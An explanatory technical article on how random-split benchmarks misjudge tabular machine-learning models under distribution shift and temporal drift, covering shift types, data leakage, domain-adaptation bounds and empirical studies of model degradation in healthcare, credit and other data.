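# Evaluating machine-learning models under distribution shift and over time: what i.i.d. benchmarks miss

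## What does an i.i.d. benchmark assume about the data a model will meet?

A machine-learning model learns from recorded examples to make predictions about new ones. To test it, researchers hold back some of the recorded examples during training and compare the model's predictions on them with the known answers. They use the resulting score to predict how well the model will perform in use, such as at a bank, hospital or delivery firm. The less the held-back examples resemble the ones that arrive later, the less reliable that prediction is. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. It can develop over time (temporal drift) or appear when the model moves to another hospital, region or customer group (domain shift).

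Most benchmarks, the public tests researchers use to compare models, leave out such a mismatch. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the usual method to a simple procedure: split the data into a training set and a test set, let people do anything they like with the training set, and rank the models on the test set. The split is usually random.

### Rows, labels and held-back data

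Much of the research on this problem uses tabular data, in which each row describes one case, such as a loan. The columns, or features, hold what the lender knew when it granted the loan, such as the borrower's income and debts. One more column, the label, holds what the model should predict, such as whether the borrower defaulted. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, write such a table as n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of features and label, and the task as finding a function f that predicts an unseen row's label well from its features. The task is classification if the label is a category and regression if it is a number.

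The model fits its parameters to the training data. Scoring it on those same rows would be worthless because, as scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* explains, a model that repeated the labels it had seen would get a perfect score and predict nothing useful. Practitioners also have to choose settings that training doesn't determine, such as how deep a decision tree may grow. They try several and keep the one that does best on a separate portion, the validation data. After a hundred tries the best validation score is partly luck, so the test data must stay untouched until the settings are chosen. Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. The practitioner cuts the data into k parts, trains on all but one, scores on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once.

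### What shuffling takes for granted

An i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") benchmark assumes that every row is drawn from one unchanging distribution and that earlier draws do not influence later ones. According to scikit-learn's documentation, this common assumption rarely holds in practice. Ten purchases by the same customer are not independent, and loans from before and after a recession do not come from the same distribution.

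A random split needs less than this, however. *Beyond IID* (2026), the paper behind a large tabular benchmark called BeyondArena, points out that the training and test rows need only be exchangeable, which means that their joint probability stays the same under any reordering:

P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z₍π(1)₎, …, z₍π(n)₎) for every permutation π, where z is a row with its label.

Examples are exchangeable if their order carries no information. Suppose a box holds ten loan files, two of them defaults, and a clerk draws two files without putting the first one back. The draws are not independent, because a default on the first draw makes a default on the second less likely. But they are exchangeable, because "default, then repaid" has the same probability (2/10 × 8/9) as "repaid, then default" (8/10 × 2/9).

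Shuffling a finished table before splitting it makes the training and test rows exchangeable, regardless of how the data arose. An i.i.d. benchmark also assumes that the rows a model meets in use are exchangeable with those in the table, and this assumption can fail. For example, shuffling this year's loans does not ensure that next year's loans will resemble them.

### How a distribution can change

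The joint distribution p(x, y) of features and label factorises in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

For loans, p(x) is how common each kind of borrower is, and p(y|x) is the default rate among borrowers of that kind. p(y) is the overall default rate, and p(x|y) is the mix of borrowers among those who default and among those who repay. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies shifts by which of these four distributions change and which stay the same.

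- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same.
- **Label shift:** p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same.
- **Concept shift:** the relation between features and label changes, so that both p(y|x) and p(x|y) move. In the strict form that *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses, p(x) stays fixed.

A hypothetical lender grants 1,000 loans in the training year, and 100 borrowers default. The next year it again grants 1,000 loans, and 160 default. Any of the three shifts could explain the increase. The "predicted" column shows the result of applying the training year's default rates (20% for low-income borrowers, 4% for high-income ones) to the new borrowers.

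| | Low-income borrowers | High-income borrowers | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training year | 375, of whom 20% default | 625, of whom 4% default | 100 | 100 |
| Covariate shift | 750, of whom 20% default | 250, of whom 4% default | 160 | 160 |
| Label shift | 400, of whom 30% default | 600, of whom 6.7% default | 104 | 160 |
| Concept shift | 375, of whom 36% default | 625, of whom 4% default | 100 | 160 |

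Under covariate shift, the lender has moved into poorer districts but the old default rates still hold. A model that learned those rates still predicts the total correctly, so the literature usually treats this as the mildest case. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, warn that this depends on the model being right in regions where it saw few or no training rows. In their simulations, random forests (averages of many decision trees) had trouble extrapolating even when the true relation was a straight line.

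Under label shift there are more defaulters, but three quarters of them still have low incomes, against one third of repayers, as in the training year. González and colleagues stress that p(y|x) changes even so. By Bayes' rule, a higher overall default rate raises the rate within each income group, here from 20% to 30% for people with low incomes and from 4% to 6.7% for everyone else. A change in p(y|x) alone therefore does not prove concept shift.

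Under concept shift, for example, the same mix of people may apply for loans, but low-income borrowers default far more often than before. For credit scoring, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common cause.

The lender wants to know early which of these shifts is happening, but defaults take months to show, so at first it sees only the new borrowers' incomes. In the concept-shift row, those incomes have not changed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme example in which every label flips while the inputs stay the same, so unlabelled data look just as they did before. The chapter concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate. In the label-shift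 row, the number of low-income borrowers rises from 375 to 400, which fits both a small covariate shift with 104 defaults to come and a label shift with 160. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that when the new labels are missing, one cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift using the data alone.

Knowledge of causes can help in choosing which kind of shift to assume. Covariate shift is the natural assumption where the features cause the label, and label shift where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Real drift rarely fits one category, and Cai and Ye describe temporal shift as all three at once. Sometimes the model itself causes the drift. In the textbook's example, a lender notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers and starts lending by footwear. Before long,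 every applicant wears Oxfords without having become more creditworthy.

Papers in this field use terms inconsistently. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" and "target shift", and Hornung and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change over time, including changes in p(x) alone.

### Choosing the split

A random split draws the test rows at random from the whole table. A temporal split trains on rows from before a cut-off date and tests on rows from after it. A grouped split puts all rows of one entity, such as a patient or a hospital, in either the training set or the test set, so the model is tested only on entities it has never seen. Temporal and grouped splits each control for only one thing, so a temporal split can put the same customer in both sets, and a grouped split can put the same month in both.

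A careful evaluation splits the data twice. The outer split sets aside the final test data, and the inner split divides the rest into a training set for fitting the model and a validation set for choosing its settings. The two splits can use different methods. For example, a researcher can hold back the latest year for the final test and split the earlier years randomly into training and validation sets.

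The right outer split depends on the task. *Beyond IID* illustrates this with two fraud analysts who have the same transaction data. Alice wants to find fraud in past transactions so that investigators can follow it up. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so his model must classify future transactions.

Alice can use a random split. Her transactions are not independent (one stolen card can produce a string of them), but the ones she needs to judge come from the same historical pool as the ones she trains on, so they are exchangeable. A temporal split would make her model look worse than it is, because it would withhold examples from the period she is investigating. Bob needs a temporal split, because a random one would overstate the performance of any model that benefits from temporal leakage, meaning information about the test period that reaches the model during training. Whether data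 can be treated as i.i.d. therefore depends on how they will be used.

Hornung and colleagues state the same idea as a general rule, that the test data should reflect the new observations the model will have to handle. They also apply it to grouped data, such as records from households. An ordinary random split is appropriate if the model will serve households already in the training data. If it will serve new households, which is far more common, the split has to keep all of a household's records on the same side. When the intended use is uncertain, a wrong guess that makes the score too optimistic generally does more damage than one that makes it too pessimistic.

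### Predicting in the future and predicting for the future

Bob's task resembles time-series forecasting, but *Beyond IID* distinguishes the two. A forecaster has data up to time t and must immediately predict the values for the coming days or months. In a temporal tabular task, the practitioner trains the model at time t and then deploys it. When a case arrives at a later time s, the model uses the case's features at s to predict its label at s.

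A bank is forecasting if, in January, it estimates how many loans will default in each month up to June. If it instead trains a model in January and uses it in June to score an application, using the applicant's June income, the task is temporal tabular. A fair test of a temporal tabular model may include features from after the cut-off date, but never labels from after it. Giving a forecasting model later data could ruin the test, because that data may contain the answer, such as a stock price that anyone could look up by then. The time until the next retraining limits a temporal tabular model.

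### Models and scores

Several families of models recur in the tabular experiments. Gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Plain neural networks, or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), pass the features of a row through several layers of weighted sums. Retrieval-based models, such as TabR and ModernNCA, look up the training rows most similar to the new row and predict from their labels.

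Tabular foundation models are trained in advance on a very large number of other tables. One of them, TabPFN, is trained on millions of synthetic datasets. It then takes in a whole new training table as context and predicts the test rows in a single pass, with no further fitting, as Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) describe in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*.

Researchers often use ROC AUC to score such models on yes-or-no labels. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a default, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. For numerical labels, the usual measure is RMSE, the square root of the average squared error. It is in the same units as the label and gives large errors heavy weight.

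A shift can change a metric in unexpected ways. A model that gives every low-income borrower in the table above a 20% risk and every high-income borrower 4% has an ROC AUC of 0.71 in the training year. Under covariate shift, its AUC drops to 0.61 although both probabilities are still correct, because most borrowers now fall into the same income group and the model cannot rank borrowers within a group. Under label shift, it stays at 0.71. Under concept shift, where the predicted number of defaults is furthest off, it rises to 0.78. Researchers often report the shift gap, which is performance on data from the training distribution (in-distribution, or ID) minus performance on data from a different one (out-of-distribution, or OOD). A positive gap may mean that the model learned something that no longer holds, or only that the new cases are harder to tell apart.

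Errors in different units, such as dollars and days, can't be meaningfully averaged to compare models across datasets. One solution is to rank the models on each dataset and average each model's ranks, but this ignores how much better one model is than another. Elo, a rating system from chess, converts pairwise wins and losses into ratings, and the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one model beats the other. BeyondArena sets its Elo scale so that XGBoost with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

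Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, such as those from a random test and a temporal one. To calculate it, subtract the number of model pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divide by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so a tau of 0.6 means that 11 pairs are in opposite orders in the two rankings, and the two best models may well be one of those pairs.

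## Why can a random split give the wrong score and the wrong winner?

A random split scatters the test rows over the whole period in the table. For nearly every test row, the training set then contains rows from the same week or day, and often from the same customer or machine. A model in use has only older data to learn from, so the random-split score is usually too high. The split can also rank the wrong model first, because some kinds of model gain far more from these closely related rows than others do.

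### Filling gaps and extrapolating

Suppose a firm's table covers 12 months, with the same number of rows in each. The average label, or level, rises by 2 every month, from 2 in month 1 to 24 in month 12. Labels scatter around the level with a standard deviation of 3, and no feature explains the scatter, so no model can get an RMSE below 3.

Model A learns the average label of each month in its training data. For a month without training data, it predicts the average from the nearest month that has some. A decision tree behaves like this, since it gives the same prediction for every date after its last cut. Model B follows the rising trend. It is cruder, but its RMSE is 4 in every month, including future ones.

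With a random split, all 12 months appear in the training data. A recovers each level almost exactly, scores about 3.0 and beats B. Now train both models on months 1 to 9 and test them on months 10 to 12. A predicts the level of month 9, which is 18, for all three test months. The true levels are 20, 22 and 24, so it misses by 2, 4 and 6. Its mean squared error is the variance of the noise plus the average squared miss:

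9 + (2² + 4² + 6²)/3 = 9 + 56/3 ≈ 27.7

That gives an RMSE of about 5.3. B still has 4.0 and wins.

The random test correctly measured how well A predicts for dates that fall between its training dates. But the firm needs to know how well A predicts after the last training date, and a random test contains hardly any such cases.

The models' ranking does not always reverse. A third model, C, could learn monthly averages as A does but make further errors that raise its RMSE on the random test to 4.

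| RMSE | Random split | Month 10 | Month 11 | Month 12 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Model B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Model C | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Moving to later months adds 56/3, or about 18.7, to the squared error of both A and C, so A stays ahead of C. Two models switch places only if the leader's error rises more than the other's, by more than the original lead. A's squared error is 7 lower than B's on the random test, but it then rises by 18.7 while B's does not rise, so B overtakes A. B and C tie on the random test, so the firm can't tell from that test how far apart they will be later.

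Nearly equal losses do occur in practice. Roth (2026) recalls in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* that every model lost between 11 and 14 percentage points of accuracy on a new test set for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Researchers had built the new set by following the original procedure. Because the losses were so similar, any two models more than 3 points apart on the old test must have kept their order, even though all the old scores were too high.

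### Near-copies on both sides of the split

Model A needed only other rows from the same month. Many tables offer much closer neighbours. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), which presents a dataset for monitoring water quality, gives an extreme case. Its sensors record a row every one or two seconds, so consecutive rows are almost identical, and shuffling leaves near-copies of most test rows in the training set. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the five most similar training rows, "effectively looks up the answer". It reached a macro-F1 of 0.983. (F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, macro-F1 averages this over the classes, and 1 is perfect.)

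That first version of the data had other leaks, including disguised copies of the input columns. On the cleaned version, a random forest scored 0.976 with a random split and 0.341 with a chronological one. The chronological score comes from a single run. It also reflects real changes in the data over time, so near-copies can't explain the whole difference.

Popular benchmarks have the same fault. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) checked 100 datasets that researchers use to compare tabular models and found leaks in 11. In one, the task is to predict whether electricity prices in New South Wales will go up or down. With a random split, retrieval-based models can get nearly 100% of the answers right, which would be impossible in practice. In another, the task is to predict how many shared bicycles are in use at a given time, and the training set contains the demand at neighbouring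 times. Among the datasets without such faults, 53 might drift because they were collected over time. Only 15 have the timestamps needed for a temporal split.

Group leakage works the same way, except that the near-copies come from one entity instead of one moment. A hand-gesture dataset in the TabReD review consists of seven videos of three people. A random split puts parts of each video on both sides, so the score doesn't measure how well a model handles a new person or a new recording of a familiar one. *Beyond IID* reports an experiment on the musk dataset, whose rows describe different shapes of the same molecules. When all shapes of a molecule stayed on one side, the models made errors and differed in performance. With a random split, almost all of them had an error of zero, and the model rankings from the two splits agreed only moderately (Kendall's tau 0.60). In a second grouped dataset,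 on the running times of algorithms, tau was 0.49.

Group leakage is not always this severe. On a table of advertisement clicks, Roth found that putting rows from the same advertisement in both the training and test sets raised ROC AUC by only 0.01. The effect is probably larger for rows from the same patient or customer, but researchers can't check this on most public tables because the identity columns were removed before upload.

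Such mistakes are common in published work. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) lists potential sources of leakage in 45 cases. In 26.7% of them, researchers had mishandled hierarchies in the data, such as many images from one patient, and in 20% the training and test samples were not independent. Temporal leakage accounted for 2.2%. A running survey by Kapoor and Narayanan, cited by Roth, had listed 648 papers with leakage in 30 fields by mid-2024.

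Near-copies can also make the wrong model win. Roth put copies of test rows into the training data of six kinds of model, then divided each model's average rise in AUC by the spread of that rise across datasets. With 10% duplication, this ratio was 0.37 for naive Bayes, a simple model that treats each feature separately, and 1.11 for decision trees. Logistic regression, XGBoost, random forests and nearest neighbours fell in between, in increasing order. The more closely a model can fit individual rows, the more it gains from copies, even if it is no better on new cases.

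Rubachev and colleagues suspect something similar behind the rank changes they saw between random and temporal tests. Retrieval-based models use old rows to predict new ones, and drift makes the old rows less useful. Boosted trees may owe part of their lead on random tests to temporal leakage. Both are hypotheses that the study did not test separately. Its tables also have many noisy and overlapping features, which could cause a model to retrieve the wrong rows even without drift.

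### Features that reveal the period

Model A could learn monthly averages only because some feature identified the month. A running row number or the central bank's interest rate can do this just as well as a date. For example, if the base rate was 4.25% during only one unusually good quarter, a lender's model might learn that loans granted at that rate rarely default. This rule works on a random test set because the test loans granted at that rate come from the same good quarter, but it fails if the rate returns to 4.25% in a recession.

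Identifiers do the same for entities. *Aeolus* (2025), which presents a flight-delay dataset, warns that features such as user identifiers can artificially raise scores on existing benchmarks. In an eye-movement dataset that Rubachev and colleagues reviewed, some models predicted the label perfectly from the number of the assignment a participant was working on. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) found that many tables on OpenML, a public repository, contain identifiers or information that would not be available at prediction time. OpenML lets people mark columns that a model should ignore, but the marks can be missing or incomplete.

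A temporal split can expose a feature that only identifies the period, because the test period is new, but it cannot expose a feature that contains the answer. In one dataset in the TabReD review, the target is the time a computer takes to multiply two matrices, and the features include three other measurements of that same time. Later rows would include these measurements too, so a temporal test would inflate the score just as much, and the only remedy is to remove those columns.

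### A changing relation between features and label

Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, and the old data may contain no example of the new relation. A random split hides this problem because it puts examples from both before and after the change in the training set.

Suppose 20% of a lender's low-income borrowers default in the first half of a year and 36% in the second, with equal numbers of loans in each half. A model trained on a random sample of the year's loans, without the date as an input, predicts 28%. The test data come from the same mixture, so 28% default there too and the model looks well calibrated. But if the new rate persists, 36% will default next year. A model trained on the first half and tested on the second would have predicted 20% against an actual 36%, and the lender would have noticed the problem.

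To measure how much time alone inflates a random score, Roth compared two procedures with equal amounts of training data. In a simpler comparison, the model trained only on early data would usually have fewer rows to learn from. The first procedure repeatedly trained a model on all rows up to a date and tested it on the period that followed. The second used the same set sizes but shuffled the rows first. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, shuffling raised AUC by 0.023 on average. On 92 tables of currency prices, which Roth included as a control because they should contain no exploitable pattern over time, the difference was −0.006.

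The difference varied widely around the average. Shuffling raised the score on only eight of the 14 datasets. For credit-card fraud, the difference was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 on the full 284,000. Fourteen datasets are too few to tell what would happen on a typical table, but they show that a random split can be harmless when the data drifts little, even if the rows have dates.

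Scores can also improve over time. Rubachev and colleagues found that errors on a loan-default dataset fell as the test data got further from the training period. They point out that later labels may contain less noise, and that a model trained on data from the later period would have done even better. A small or negative shift gap therefore doesn't prove that a model is unaffected by drift.

### What theory can guarantee

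Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a yes-or-no classifier can do on new data. Call the training distribution the source, S, and the distribution in use the target, T. Let H be the set of models a learner can choose from, such as all linear classifiers. ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of cases that a model h gets wrong under S and T. For every h in H,

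ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

A random test estimates the source error, ε_S(h). The distance d(S, T) compares the inputs only. Take two models in H that disagree on 10% of inputs under S and on 40% under T, a change of 0.3. Half of d is the largest such change that any pair of models in H can produce. Researchers can estimate it without target labels, for example by training a classifier to tell source rows from target rows. The more easily it separates them, the greater the distance. Finally, λ is the best achievable joint error:

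λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

If λ is large, no model in H does well on both distributions, and a good source score promises nothing.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

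Since λ includes an error on the target, nobody can estimate it without target labels. In the flipped-label example from Dive into Deep Learning, d is zero and a perfect source model has ε_S = 0, but each model's two errors add up to 1, so λ = 1. Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible in their experiments and remarked that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source model. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) derives a related bound and also neglects the corresponding term, assuming it is low. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists a small λ and similar inputs as separate conditions for success. *Rural Readiness* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, target labels hardly reduce the amount of source data a learner needs until there are enough of them to learn from the target alone.

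The bound is also very loose. When researchers estimate d from m unlabelled rows of each distribution, they have to add

4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the models in H are, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews, with v = 1,601 and at most 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With δ = 0.05, this term alone comes to about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They left it out and warned that their curves were not numerical stand-ins for the true error. The curves did have the right shape, and reviews of more distant product types led to higher errors.

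The greater flexibility of neural networks makes the problem worse. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) listed 25 papers with such bounds, none of which had computed its whole bound. They then computed four bounds on two image tasks, under the favourable assumptions that p(y|x) stayed fixed and the source covered every kind of target input. All four exceeded 1, and some became informative only after the researchers used part of the training data to choose a better reference point for the calculation.

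Even a tight version of the bound could not predict a reversal between models in H, because d and λ are the same for all of them and the bound therefore ranks them by source error. Trees and linear models belong to different sets with different values of d and λ, but good models usually differ by only a few hundredths, which is much less than the slack in the bound.

### When a temporal split is too pessimistic

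Some tasks do consist of filling gaps. In *Beyond IID*, for example, an analyst looks for fraud in past transactions. If the firm in the worked example wants to reconstruct missing labels from months 1 to 12, it should choose model A, which has an RMSE of 3.0. If it tested on months 10 to 12 instead, it would measure A's RMSE as 5.3 and choose B.

A temporal split can also test a model too far ahead. If the firm retrains at the end of every month, it never has to predict more than one month beyond its data. Only the month 10 column of the table then matters, and there A has the lower RMSE, 3.6 against 4.0. If the level rises a little each day and the firm retrains daily, A falls behind the level by less than 0.1 and its RMSE returns to about 3.0. A test on a distant period would reject the better model because of errors that retraining prevents. In Cai and Ye's experiments on real tabular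 data, training on rows close to the test period also improved accuracy.

Frequent retraining helps only if labels arrive quickly. A lender that waits six months to learn whether a loan has defaulted has no complete labels for loans made in the last six months, even if it retrains every night. The gap between training and test data should therefore match the age of the newest labeled data the model will have when it is in use.

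A temporal test can also understate performance because it withholds the newest rows from training. Most practitioners retrain on all their data before deployment, so the deployed model is trained on more rows, and more recent ones, than the model they tested. BeyondArena limits this effect by moving the cut-off date back several times and skipping any date that would leave less than half of the data for training.

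## How much do models lose over years of real data?

Researchers have tested models on years of weather data, insurance claims, hospital records and Android apps, and report losses ranging from nothing to most of a model's accuracy. Some of this variation is real, and some arises because studies measure the loss in two ways that often give different results. Many compare a model's score on later data with its score at the time of training. Others train a second model on the later data and check how far the old one falls behind it.

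### One model on earlier and later data

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, used the first method on 32 datasets. These covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, departure delays at 15 US airports and the daily prices of 11 stocks. On each dataset they tested ridge regression (a linear model), a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it and tested the model after a random delay, without retraining. They then divided the later mean squared error (MSE) by the error at the time of training:

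relative error after d days = MSE(t₀ + d) / MSE(t₀)

Models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of dataset and model. The paper does not report how much error had to grow to count as getting worse, or how much it grew on average. In its examples, some models kept nearly the same error for several years, some got worse gradually, and some worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network failed abruptly while ridge regression stayed accurate. In other cases, the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors widened, which a check on the typical error would miss.

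Vela and colleagues had left out datasets with abrupt changes in the target, so they concluded that ageing comes more from the models than from the data. Some of the ageing may occur simply because stock prices tend to rise and a random forest, like model A in the earlier example, cannot predict values above those in its training data. Seasons matter too. A neural network trained on only three months of weather data had errors that rose and fell over the year, with higher peaks than one trained on a full year.

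Later papers sometimes cite the 91% figure for claims it can't support. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that most clinical AI models lose substantial effectiveness within years, but the study's only hospital data are about waiting times.

### An old and a new model on the same data

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, used the second method on the records of more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They predicted 242 outcomes, each of them a diagnosis, an abnormal lab result or a medical procedure in the next three months. For each outcome and year, they trained one logistic regression on the previous year's records and another on the current year's. They tested both on held-out records from the current year:

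loss from using the old model = AUC(new model, new data) − AUC(old model, new data)

The study counted a shift if this difference was above 0.01 and statistically significant. Of 1,010 tasks (each one outcome in one year), 98 (9.7%) met this standard. Of those, 62 were in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when about a quarter of outcomes shifted, compared with fewer than 5% of the tasks in earlier years.

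For comparison, Ji and colleagues applied the first method, which flagged 72 tasks. In 35 of these, the old model's score had dropped but a new model did not do clearly better. For example, the 2017 model for slow blood clotting did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but so did a model trained on 2018 data. The first method also missed 61 tasks where retraining would have helped. For example, the 2019 model for colonoscopies scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, but a 2020 model scored higher still.

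Vela and colleagues followed some models for years and counted increases in error without stating how large they were. Ji and colleagues looked one year ahead and counted a model's decline only if a better model existed. The difference between 91% and 9.7% therefore does not show that insurance claims are more stable than weather or flight delays.

An average over all patients can also hide a loss in a smaller group. Ji and colleagues looked for such groups by training a decision tree to pick out patients for whom the old model did worse than the new one, then comparing the models on held-out patients from that group. They found an affected group in 93.0% of tasks. Each search looked for a group with a problem, so this result doesn't mean that the old models failed most patients. The search could also use the outcome to define the group. For example, if screening for a cancer starts at age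 45 instead of 50, the affected group might be people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer, and a clinic can't identify them in advance.

Some shifts came from record-keeping. Laboratories estimate kidney function with a formula, and many in the data switched to a newer one in 2018. The records listed results from the two formulas as separate outcomes. A model trained in 2017 could correctly predict poor kidney function, but its prediction counted as wrong if the laboratory had recorded the result under the new formula. When Ji and colleagues merged the outcomes, the 2017 and 2018 models both reached an AUC of about 0.91 on 2018 data, so retraining was unnecessary.

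Other shifts reflected real changes in care. After Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, stopped paying for inpatient consultations, the share of patients with congestive heart failure who received one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, a much steeper drop than among patients overall. This is concept shift, because the probability of a consultation changed for patients with the same diagnosis.

### A benchmark chosen for its drift

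*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) consists of six tasks built from images, text and hospital records. Models were trained on the early years of each dataset, then tested on held-out examples from those years and on later examples. The table shows the results of ordinary training, measured by AUC for predicting hospital deaths and by accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Training years | Later years | Drop in points |
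|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from US school portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Field of a research paper from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

The abstract of Yao and colleagues' paper reports an average drop of 20%, but the scores in its table give a smaller drop of 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets on which performance dropped substantially, so neither figure describes a typical dataset. Roth's 14 tabular datasets with dates did not have to meet this condition, and shuffling the data raised the score on only eight of them.

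The drop did not always grow with time. On the school portraits, models trained on photographs from before 1970 did better on some years in the 1990s than on the early 1980s.

### Ranking and calibration can fail separately

A model can lose its ability to rank cases by risk (discrimination) or to give probabilities that match actual frequencies (calibration). If a disease becomes twice as common in every group of patients, the model may rank patients almost as well as before, but its predicted risks will be half what they should be. A clinic that treats the 100 patients at highest risk may not notice, but one that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10% will miss many people.

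*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study that followed seven models over nine years. The models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They ranked patients as well as before, but their probabilities became less accurate as the injury rate and its relation to the predictors changed. A hospital that tracked only AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed this decline.

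A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, sort the predictions into bins, such as risks of 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |average prediction − observed frequency|

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.071 to 0.081 for credit models on later data, so predicted risks were off by about 7 or 8 percentage points on average. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities without retraining it, reduced the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.029. Most of the error was therefore in the scale of the probabilities. A lender could not have made this correction at the time, because the correction relied on labels from the later period.

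The same study shows why later results need a reference score from the training period. On later data, the random forest had a calibration slope of about 0.64, where 1 is ideal and lower values mean overconfidence. But the slope was already about 0.58 on data like its training data, so drift had not caused the overconfidence.

### Nineteen years of kidney patients

In *Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, which is undated but cites work from 2026, Campos, Rocha and colleagues compared tree ensembles with newer tabular foundation models at predicting whether a Brazilian kidney patient dies in a given year. They used a registry of 9.6 million records on 67,267 people from 1997 to 2015. For each test year from 2007 to 2015, they retrained three tree ensembles on the preceding 3 to 10 years of data. They gave the same windows to two standard foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, and to Drift-Resilient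 TabPFN, which also receives the year of each row. The foundation models could take in only about 3,000 patient-years per class, while the trees used the whole balanced training set.

| Model (10-year window) | F1 for deaths, 2007–2015 | ECE, 2007–2015 | F1 for deaths, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.238 | 0.180 | 0.164 |
| LightGBM | 0.247 | 0.177 | 0.178 |
| Random forest | 0.197 | 0.089 | 0.109 |
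| TabPFN | 0.221 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
| TabICL | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.109 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.316 | 0.240 | 0.212 |

The best model depended on the measure. Drift-Resilient TabPFN was best at identifying deaths but had the second-worst calibration, while the random forest had the best calibration and the lowest average F1. TabICL was best at ranking patients by survival over two years, but its score of 0.54 was barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

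The calibration errors are hard to attribute to drift. Campos and colleagues trained every model on equal numbers of patients who died and patients who survived, but only 4% to 26% of patients in the test years died. Such training tends to make predicted risks too high even if nothing changes over time.

Two administrative changes affected the registry. In 2012, new billing rules altered how often clinics recorded certain medicines. Campos and colleagues describe a sudden decline in all models that year, but their figures are less clear. One of their metrics, PR-AUC, measures how well a model finds the deaths without raising many false alarms. It was slightly higher in 2012 than in stable years for four of the five models with published figures.

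In 2015, the records were cut short, and recorded mortality fell from about 10% to 4.2%. The standard foundation models lost more than 10% of their macro-F1, the tree ensembles about 9.4% and Drift-Resilient TabPFN about 3%. Annual retraining could not prevent these losses because the change came after the last training year.

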